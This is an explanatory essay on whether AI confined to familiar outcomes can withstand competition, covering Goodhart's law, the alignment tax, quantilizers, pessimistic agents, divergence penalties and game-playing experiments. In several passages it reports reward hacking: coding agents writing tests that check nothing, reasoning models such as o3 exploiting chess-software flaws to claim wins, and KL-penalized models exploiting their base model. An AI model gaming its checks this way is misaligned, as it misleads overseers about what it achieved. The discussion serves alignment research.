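# Competitive pressure against AI systems restricted to familiar outcomes

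## Restricting AI to familiar outcomes, and the argument that rivals would defeat it

A familiar outcome is a state of the world similar enough to past and present experience that people can confidently judge whether it is good or bad. A city with less malaria is a familiar outcome, unlike a population of digital minds edited to feel constant bliss. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would confine advanced AI to familiar outcomes. A restricted system is one built or ordered to work within that limit. It could still do a great deal, such as running a power grid or designing a vaccine.

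The standard objection to these proposals is that competition would defeat them. A less constrained rival, meaning a firm or state whose AI may also pursue unfamiliar outcomes, has more options, so it should do better at whatever the competition rewards. Users of restricted systems must then drop the restriction or fall behind. On this view, the restriction may not last even if it is wise.

### Measures that fail at the extremes

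Part of the case for the restriction comes from Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People adopt a measure because it correlates with something they care about, but when they push hard on the measure, the correlation breaks down.

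The simplest model is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure that a system maximizes, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Picking the option with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high ξ. This happens with any inexact measure and is often mild. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of an option's measured advantage is error, but the top-scoring option still has the highest expected G.

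El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that if the error ξ follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal G, then the measure M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. Enormous errors dominate the best scores, and further optimization does harm. If G has the heavier tail, optimization can stay useful, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, because that would take a mathematical description of G, and developers use M precisely because they lack one. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. They also call the harmful case a plausible default. This claim is weaker, because it rests on the many ways a measure can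 miss what people want, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

Restrictions on outcomes most directly address what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimizing a measure moves the world into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In their example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that is correct near the ground fails higher up, however carefully it was fitted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that such failures often come with little or no warning. An AI can avoid them by keeping to typical outputs, which it stops doing if it optimizes too hard.

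Restricting AI to familiar outcomes does not solve the general problem of bad measures. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes coding agents that, when told to maximize test coverage, write tests that run every line of a program but check none of its logic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an earlier example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a system trained on a learned measure of quality may produce longer answers that are no better. Worthless tests and padded answers are both familiar outcomes, so a restricted system could still produce them. But a programmer who reads such a test knows that it is worthless, and the restriction is meant to preserve that ability to recognize a bad result.

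### Moral views that part at the extremes

The model above assumes that a true goal G exists and is merely hard to measure. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) puts that in doubt. Even when two traits are strongly correlated, they rarely peak in the same person. The person with the strongest grip, for example, usually does not have the strongest arm. Measures of happiness diverge in the same way. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. People learn the word "happiness" from clear cases like this one, but such cases do not settle which measure the word refers to.

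Alexander thinks that morality has the same structure. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based ethics all favor charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because they were all fitted to the same ordinary cases, which he calls Mediocristan. Far outside it, in Extremistan, a utilitarian might want to convert the matter of the universe into nervous tissue feeling euphoria. A religious moralist would consider this an abomination, not merely second best. Alexander compares these moral systems to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers on that stretch need not know which line they are on. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, at the other end of the map.

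The split also runs through individuals. Alexander describes his own sense of right as a wish to follow every line at once, so every choice beyond the junction repels him. Maier and colleagues make a similar point using experimental psychology. People's choices depart systematically from the axioms of expected utility, and even one person rarely has a coherent G. If that is right, better measurement cannot solve the problem, since there may be nothing definite to measure outside the familiar region. Alexander notes that this argument troubles only those who think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions could accept an extreme outcome if those facts made it right.

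One commenter on the essay suggested taking a set of utility functions Uᵢ, one for each "line", and scaling them so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases. The system then chooses the action a whose lowest expected score across the set is highest, which means maximizing minᵢ E[Uᵢ | a]. This is ordinary maximization when the functions agree, but if an action's result is abominable under one moral view, the low score from that view rules it out. The commenter said this guarantees a world no worse than Mediocristan, but that holds only if the set contains the views that matter and staying in Mediocristan remains possible.

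Another reader doubted that people can still stay within the shared region of familiar outcomes. The reader argued that technology has been carrying people out of it since about 1800, and that older norms already fail to cover questions such as factory farming. This is a serious difficulty for restricting AI to familiar outcomes, because what is familiar changes over time, and a developer would need a rule for deciding when a once-strange outcome has become ordinary.

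### Familiar outcomes and familiar methods

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. By the program's own estimate, the chance that a human would play there was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game. The move was strange, but winning a game of Go is a familiar outcome. Similarly, an AI could find a drug that cures a known disease through a search no chemist can follow. A restriction on outcomes permits both, while a restriction on methods, which keeps a system close to what people usually do, forbids them.

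Many technical designs restrict an AI's methods rather than its outcomes. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best portion of a range of ordinary actions. Measurements of the performance lost under such a design may overstate the loss from restricting outcomes where unusual methods can produce familiar outcomes, or understate it if a contest rewards unfamiliar outcomes.

The line between actions and outcomes is not always sharp. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win once they inferred that they could not win by legal play. Move 37 was also a surprising route to victory, but it was a legal move in a game of Go that Lee Sedol really lost, and the chess engine was never beaten at chess. A restriction on outcomes therefore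 has to cover more than the recorded result, including side effects such as a drug factory polluting a river. An overseer can compare an action with human habits before anyone carries it out, but has to predict whether its consequences will be familiar.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose limiting an AI system's conduct while leaving its goals open. The system would predict which of its plans violate widely accepted rights against interference, such as the rights to life and property, and discard those plans. Courts or similar bodies would settle what counts as a violation. Like a restriction to familiar outcomes, this approach relies on judgments that people already share, but it is looser because a very strange future might violate nobody's rights.

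### The alignment tax and three ways to fall behind

Alignment researchers call the burden of such limits the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum, says this includes the extra money, developer time and computing power an aligned system needs, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, where no one has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a level where alignment removes all of the system's usefulness. The part of the tax that bears most directly on competition is the performance gap, meaning how much worse a restricted system does than a less constrained one at what the competition rewards.

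Researchers usually report the alignment tax as the difference in test scores before and after safety training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, found no mathematical definition in the literature and proposed one. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations. The tax rate τ, between 0 and 1, is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. If training can shift the representations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At a tax rate of 0.36, a developer could get 80 percent of the maximum safety gain without losing capability. The tax can even be negative, when a gain in capability also improves safety.

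Young also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow, because larger models have room to keep unrelated features apart, but that the part caused by real overlap between safety and capability will remain. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a straight direction inside the model. Some experiments support this for the refusal of harmful requests, but whether it extends to a goal as diffuse as avoiding unfamiliar outcomes is an open question.

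*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how expensive it is to build and run) and date (how soon it is ready). A restricted system can fall behind on any of these. A restricted adviser to a government would fall behind on performance if it could not recommend the winning strategy in a crisis because that strategy led to an unprecedented political order. A restricted logistics system would fall behind on cost if it needed several times the computing power to forecast the remote effects of every delivery plan. A restricted research system would fall behind on date if its developer spent a year collecting judgments on what counts as familiar while a rival released an equally good product.

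Which failure matters depends on the contest. If one AI project could improve its system so fast that it gained decisive power, the winner would depend almost entirely on timing. In Kokotajlo's example, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses because it finishes 100 days later. If AI agents take over the economy gradually over decades, cost and performance matter, but the completion date hardly does. In a long political struggle between a few factions, the quality of each faction's AI advisers matters most.

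He applies these distinctions to impact regularization, a family of designs that make an AI avoid large effects on the world. These designs are closely related to restrictions on outcomes. He rates impact regularization as competitive on cost and fairly competitive on date. On performance, he expects it to do well in the gradual economy and very badly in the factional struggle, where advice is useful only if it has an impact. He calls these quick judgments, and no measurements support them, but they suggest that the same restriction could survive competition in one setting and fail in another.

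### The objection in four premises

Kokotajlo also gives a compact version of the competitive objection. In a contest between aligned and unaligned AIs, at least one unaligned system will cut ethical corners that the aligned ones will not, and will gain an advantage by it. Applied to restricted systems, the argument has four premises:

1. The restriction costs performance. A restricted system does worse than a less constrained one at what the competition rewards.
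2. The cost decides contests. The gap is large enough, and lasts long enough, for the less constrained side to take customers, resources or power from the other.
3. Some rival will decline the restriction.
4. Nothing stops that rival. Customers, agreements and laws all fail to keep it from using its advantage.

The conclusion is that restraint would not last, even if every developer preferred a world in which all of them used restricted systems, because developers with restricted systems would have to drop the restriction or shrink. The argument depends on all four premises.

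For premise 1, proofs can bound what a given design loses under stated assumptions, and experiments can measure the loss in particular models. But most of the experiments are about safety training or closeness to human behavior, so their results apply only partly to restrictions on outcomes.

Evidence on premise 2 comes from economics and strategy, and concerns how differences in quality or speed turn into market share or power. It includes the debate over strategy-stealing, the assumption that well-intentioned groups can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. The size of a difference matters, as well as which side it favors. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that the gains from sacrificing what people value are small, in which case only extremely intense competition on cost and performance would make them decisive. He also notes that, given enough time, minor differences can outweigh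 luck.

Premise 3 requires only one defector. Models of races between developers and the record of what firms and states have done under pressure are both relevant to it. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even without a race, developers have an incentive to build more general systems, because many practical problems call for open interaction with the world, although an AI that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts freely.

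The evidence for or against premise 4 comes from what buyers choose, how earlier agreements between rivals have held up, and how well laws reach every competitor. LessWrong reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with an alignment tax. Developers can reduce it, which would weaken premise 1, or the relevant firms and governments can be willing to accept it, which would weaken premises 3 and 4. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to agree on binding rules against AI that violates basic rights, since no government wants such systems in its own streets. That expectation covers harms that people everywhere already recognize. Unfamiliar outcomes are by definition ones on which people lack a shared judgment, and a state that expects to profit from such an outcome has less reason to sign an agreement against it.

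## How much a restricted system gives up in theory

The competitive objection assumes that restricting a system makes it perform worse. Researchers can partly test this with mathematics, because some designs are simple enough that they can prove what the designs gain and lose. Most of the proofs concern closeness to a base distribution, which is the range of actions, usually human ones, that a system treats as ordinary. This closeness is easier to define than a familiar outcome.

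Three examples of restricted designs are the quantilizer, the pessimistic agent and the KL penalty. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst case and leaves some decisions to a mentor. Developers of language models already use a KL penalty to discourage a system from departing from a base distribution.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizers, which always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI meant to make money on the stock market. If its score counts only profit, a maximizer has no reason to avoid trades that would crash the market.

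A quantilizer takes a base distribution D, a score U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible actions by U, keeps the top-ranked ones whose total probability under D is q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D. Suppose human traders would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten plans with the highest expected profit. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to plans the traders might have used.

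Now suppose that the most profitable plan would crash the market. A trader picks it one time in 1,000, the quantilizer one time in ten, and a maximizer every time. The quantilizer's rate is 100 times the human one. It cannot be higher, because the rule never multiplies the probability of any action by more than 1/q. The same limit applies to average harm. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, c(a) is never negative, and Q is the quantilizer's distribution over actions, then

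E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. People only have to trust that the base distribution does little harm on average.

In exchange, the quantilizer usually misses the best action in D, and it never takes an action outside D. Taylor proved that no other rule gives the same protection with a smaller loss of expected score relative to a maximizer. If a system makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, the bound fails when all the harm lies in that action. Among the rules that respect this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. In a reply to the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers*, one reader argued that the design suits cases where people can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative.

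That exception is a real limitation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an action's true value into the score U and a hidden part I, and assumes that the base distribution loses at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only do harm, a quantilizer guarantees a true value of at least E_Q[U] − k/q, and with a suitable q this is the best guarantee available. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the guarantee disappears. Ordinary actions might then include great harms offset by equally great benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions while dropping the beneficial ones. Only pure imitation still has a guaranteed minimum. If harms have a limit but benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, rather than from a quantilizer between the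 two.

*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theorems, treats the case without limits in either direction as the right model for a fully general, autonomous AI, because even actions that people demonstrate can have complex effects far in the future. It leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks fit the case where quantilizers work.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that quantilizes every day at q = 0.01 can make a particular two-day sequence of actions 10,000 times as likely as it was among people, and a five-day sequence 10 billion times as likely. If each day's harm depends only on that day's action, the total stays within 100 times the base level. If the harm comes from a combination of actions, as when a trader gradually corners a market, the total can be far higher. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the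 method to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice, by assuming that the harms are independent. Under that assumption, finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real goal. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score rewarded movement to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, although the real goal penalized this. Carey trained imitators on recordings of human play, quantilizers on the recordings with the highest faulty scores, and maximizers on the faulty score itself.

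The maximizers gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the real goal every time. In the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also substantially outperformed the imitator, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theorem's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained systems saw only a sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad score, but they give little reason to expect quantilizing to recover much of the performance lost through imitation.

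Quantilizers can also require a lot of computation to run. The simplest method draws about 1/q actions from a model of human behavior and keeps the best, so q = 0.01 takes about 100 draws and q = 0.000001 takes about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, argues that this probably makes the approach uncompetitive with training a bigger model for longer. A reader replied that developers might avoid the extra computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, if the safety problem were solved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizing to systems with faulty reward signals, leaves open how a system could adjust its threshold as it learns. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an unsolved problem.

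### How the gap depends on rare actions

Suppose a quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent of actions and a less constrained rival picks from the top millionth. Both draw on the same base distribution, so they differ only in how selective they are.

Assume first that payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The average payoff in the top share q is then φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff for that share, also in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the top 1 percent, the cutoff is 2.33 and the average is 2.67. For the top millionth, the cutoff is 4.75 and the average is 4.95. If the mean payoff is $100 and the standard deviation is $15, a quantilizer drawing from the top 1 percent averages about $140, and a rival drawing from the top millionth averages about $174. The rival earns about 24 percent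 more by being 10,000 times as selective.

Now assume that payoffs follow a Pareto law with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1. A share 1/x² of actions then has a payoff above x, so a few actions have very large payoffs. The cutoff for the top share q is 1/√q, and the average payoff above the cutoff is twice the cutoff. The quantilizer averages 20 and the rival 2,000, which is 100 times as much. The gap shrinks with larger exponents because very high payoffs become rarer.

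| Distribution of payoffs | Average in top 1% | Average in top millionth | Rival's payoff as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 15 | 140 | 174 | 1.2 |
| Pareto, exponent 5 | 3.1 | 19.8 | 6.3 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 7.0 | 150 | 22 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

In every row, harm is at most 100 times the base level for the quantilizer and 1,000,000 times for the rival, and actual harm may be much lower. But the same protection can reduce a firm's payoff by a fifth or by 99 percent, depending on how much of the payoff comes from rare actions. A delivery company's best schedule is probably only slightly better than its hundredth best. In drug discovery, one compound in a million may be worth more than all the others together.

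Carey's formula also shows how selective a developer should be if it bears the harm itself. Suppose ordinary actions do hidden harm averaging k = 0.01, in the same units as the payoff. With Pareto payoffs of exponent 2, the guaranteed total, which is the payoff minus the worst-case harm, is 2/√q − 0.01/q. It peaks at 100 when q is one in 10,000. At one in a million it falls to −8,000, a payoff of 2,000 minus a worst-case harm of 10,000. With normally distributed payoffs, measured in standard deviations, the best q is about 2.6 percent. Heavier tails therefore justify a looser restriction, but in both cases the best restriction is tighter than the rival's. If the harm falls on other people, though, the rival keeps its 2,000 and has no financial reason to stop.

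The calculation applies to restrictions on outcomes only if the rare, valuable actions lead to unfamiliar outcomes. A quantilizer would probably miss a one-in-a-million cure for a known disease, but a system restricted only in its outcomes could use it and match the rival.

### Planning for the worst case and deferring to a mentor

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) comes closer to restricting outcomes. The paper starts from the problem that designers cannot list every bad outcome in advance. The agent has a large set of world-models and assigns each one a probability. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any course of action. The agent also has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, and a set of guesses about how the mentor behaves. A number β between 0 and 1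 sets how pessimistic the agent is.

At each step the agent updates its probabilities and collects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward across these models is highest. To decide whether to follow that policy or ask the mentor, it samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor according to their probabilities, and computes how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the policy's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

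Suppose the agent gives three world-models probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A new plan would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while the usual plan would earn 0.6 in both. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and keeps the usual plan, because its worst result is 0.6 rather than 0.1. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new plan. An agent that maximized average reward would also take the new plan, whatever the two plans earned in the third model. If the first model is correct, as it probably is, the agent with β = 0.95 gives up a third of the available reward.

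Cohen and Hutter prove that over time the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers wish, never cause a given kind of event unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused one. The theorem covers any event that a program of limited complexity could recognize, even one the designers never thought to specify.

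This design resembles a restriction on outcomes because an event can be a result in the world as well as a type of action. The two still differ, because people could easily judge the first eradication of malaria good even though it would be unprecedented. A pessimistic agent might wait for its mentor to take that step, but a rival would not have to. Conversely, once the mentor has brought about a strange outcome, the guarantee no longer stops the agent from repeating it, because the outcome is no longer unprecedented.

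Even if these theorems hold, caution could still put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. They guarantee that the agent ends up at least as good as its mentor, but they don't limit how far a less constrained rival can outperform both. The guarantee also concerns the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor, so a firm could lose its market first. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The biggest drawback is that the exact agent is computationally intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep its properties. They also mention earlier experiments in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

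### Charging a system for leaving the base distribution

Developers can afford the third design, and they use it widely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they first train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. They then train a language model to score well on it while penalizing divergence from the original model. If π is the new policy, π₀ the original one and U the learned reward, the system maximizes

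E[U(π)] − β D_KL(π‖π₀).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the pessimistic agent's β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)). This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action has become, averaged over the new policy's actions. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for the top 1 percent and 13.8 nats for the top millionth. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the best policy with a divergence of d raises the average payoff by √(2d) standard deviations. At 4.6 nats, that is 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. A KL penalty therefore gives up less performance for the same divergence, but it also protects less, because it limits only an average and a few actions can still become far more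 likely. In this example, an action five standard deviations above the mean becomes nearly 40,000 times as likely, whereas the quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

Whether the weaker protection suffices depends on the errors in the learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. They prove that if V and X are independent, both have light tails and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. A tail is light if extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls. Under these conditions a system improves as it moves further from ordinary behavior, so a strict penalty would sacrifice true value.

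### Paying for a penalty that does not protect

The penalty for diverging from the base distribution can fail if the error in the reward has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how such errors affect a system that selects for high measured values. Kwa and colleagues show that staying close to the base distribution does not prevent the problem, because a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the original model.

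The Pareto law with exponent 2, now used as the distribution of errors, shows how this happens. Under the original policy, the average error is 2, and errors above one million occur once in a trillion outputs. Suppose a new policy produces such errors once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. These errors average two million, so they raise the overall average by 20, to about 22, while the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the new policy instead produces errors above a billion once in 100 million outputs, the average again rises by 20, but the divergence is only about 0.0000002 nats. In both cases the reward is much higher, but the true value has hardly changed because nearly every output is the same as before.

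Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some from a chat model, and found approximately normal-looking distributions, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched directly for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these in 1 percent of outputs would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to be a problem for these models, but both are small, and future reward sources may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the error and the true value are probably not independent in practice, which weakens the reassuring theorem. However, training might never find the harmful policies, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

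Their results also show that if the true value has a light tail, a firm limit on divergence limits how much the true value can improve. A developer who imposes such a limit accepts that ceiling whatever the errors look like, but gets protection only if the errors are benign.

The base distribution is another weakness, because developers cannot penalize divergence from trustworthy people directly and instead use a model that imitates them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million because it is uncertain. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never would.

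The problem is worst in new situations. In circumstances that weren't in its training data, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many behaviors, especially those with simple descriptions. "Maximize the reward" has a very simple description. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an unprecedented event, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward diverges from an ideal imitator by only a modest amount. The amount depends on the length of the shortest programs that describe the event and the goal, and on a few smaller terms. A system could act normally until some easily described event happened for the first time, and then pursue its reward in ways the imitated people never would.

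More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest unprecedented event still to come more complex, but that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues say self-driving car developers face a similar problem, because they keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a KL penalty and found that the trained model exploited the base model's reluctance to rule out simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and present it as evidence that the argument is plausibly relevant in practice, since current systems were too weak to show the full failure. The finding counts against restrictions to familiar outcomes, because the penalty constrains least in unfamiliar situations, where people most need it.

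For the heavy-tail problem there is a possible repair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π₀(x)(π(x)/π₀(x))^α.

Raising the ratio to the power α gives more weight to actions that have become much more likely. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, called the infinite-order divergence. A quantilizer limits this divergence to log(1/q). In the Pareto example, the largest ratio is at least 10 million for the first policy and 10 billion for the second. The second policy has a lower KL divergence than the first but a higher infinite-order divergence, so a limit on the infinite-order divergence would exclude both.

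Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite when rewards are sub-Weibull, a family that includes many heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi divergence kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL divergence did. Their theorem does not cover the example above, because Pareto tails are heavier than sub-Weibull tails. However, Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound on the expected reward in that example for any order above 2.

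Rényi divergence does not solve the imitation problem. In the proof by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator assigns some probability to the reward-maximizing policy, so that policy makes no action more than a certain number of times as likely as the imitator does. A limit on the largest ratio between the two probabilities excludes the policy only if the limit is below that number, which also means giving up more performance. A quantilizer built on the same imitator has the same weakness. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the failure in theory, but like the pessimistic agent it is intractable in its exact form, and nobody has yet been able to test it in practice.

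### Ordinary actions that add up to an unfamiliar world

Quantilizers and divergence penalties compare a system's actions with habitual ones, so even a perfect base distribution would not fully restrict outcomes. Suppose a million firms use quantilizers to decide which jobs to automate, and each decision is one that a sensible manager might have made. Twenty years later, hardly anyone works for a living. No firm chose that outcome, and people have little experience to judge it by. The 1/q bound would not have prevented it. Automating one more job did little harm when managers provided the base distribution and most people had jobs, but the harm may be quite different when every firm does the same.

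The pessimistic agent does somewhat better, since the events it guards against can depend on a whole history. But its guarantee covers only what the agent itself causes. A thousand agents and firms could together push a society past some threshold even if each took only steps with many precedents.

A developer who wanted to restrict outcomes would therefore have to forbid some ordinary, profitable actions because of their combined outcome. None of the three designs includes an estimate of the resulting loss. In the automation example, a firm would have to turn down a saving that any of its competitors could take without doing anything unusual.

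## What experiments show about the cost of staying close to the familiar

How much performance a restricted system loses in an experiment depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. A program that stays near human play can easily beat one that only imitates humans and still lose to one trained without any human games. The competitive objection concerns the second comparison, but many experiments report only the first.

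### Games with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried to build programs that play both well and like people. In chess they started from Maia, which predicts human moves and does no planning. Its strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess, but plays worse than they do. Jacob and colleagues added a search that looks ahead from each position, repeatedly examining the move a with the highest value of

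Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the move's estimated value, τ(a) is the probability that a human would play it, n(a) is the number of times the search has examined it, and N is the total number of examinations. The constant c sets how strongly the search favors moves that humans would play. With c = 2 and N = 49, an unexamined move that people play 30 percent of the time gets a bonus of 4.2, while one they play 0.1 percent of the time gets 0.014. The program then chooses moves in proportion to how often it examined them, which works roughly like a KL penalty for departing from human play.

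Adding search with c = 2 raised the strongest Maia model's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. With a weaker anchor, c = 0.5, accuracy fell to 52.4 percent. In Go, search improved the accuracy of a model trained on professional games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The researchers also had the searching program play 1,000 games against the imitator alone at each setting. At some settings, the program won more than 90 percent of the games and still predicted human moves better than the imitator did. Adding some planning made the program both stronger and more humanlike because strong human players plan ahead.

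The opponent in those games was an imitator that did not plan. Jacob and colleagues did not test their program against people or measure how far it fell short of an unanchored one. They note that programs such as AlphaZero, which learn without human games, play at a superhuman level. People often find those programs' moves hard to understand, even when they can question the program's analysis.

The AlphaGo programs give a rough idea of how much playing strength a system loses by staying close to human play. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol. That version had started by imitating human games, but it also had an older design. Zero's 89 to 11 win over AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because Master used nearly the same learning method but started from human games. Even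 this match does not isolate the effect of a lasting restriction, because nothing kept Master close to human play once it began playing against itself.

These results come from two-player games with a definite winner. A later experiment used no-press Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, move simultaneously and cannot talk. Players can hardly win without help from others, so it matters whether they can anticipate one another. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus, which plans as if every player gave up some advantage to stay near human habits (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022).

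In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament, each game had one AI agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Seven equal players would average a score of about 14 percent. Two versions of the agent Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd. DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but the way it played did not suit games with people.

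Diplodocus's result supports staying close to the familiar less than it appears to, because Diplodocus itself was only lightly tied to human play. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with a penalty weight of 0.0001 for departing from human play, while it assumed weights of up to 0.1 for other players. Another agent in the tournament, BRBot, had learned to exploit a model of human play and had no penalty for departing from it. BRBot averaged 23 percent, which was not clearly different from Diplodocus's score, given errors of about four points on each.

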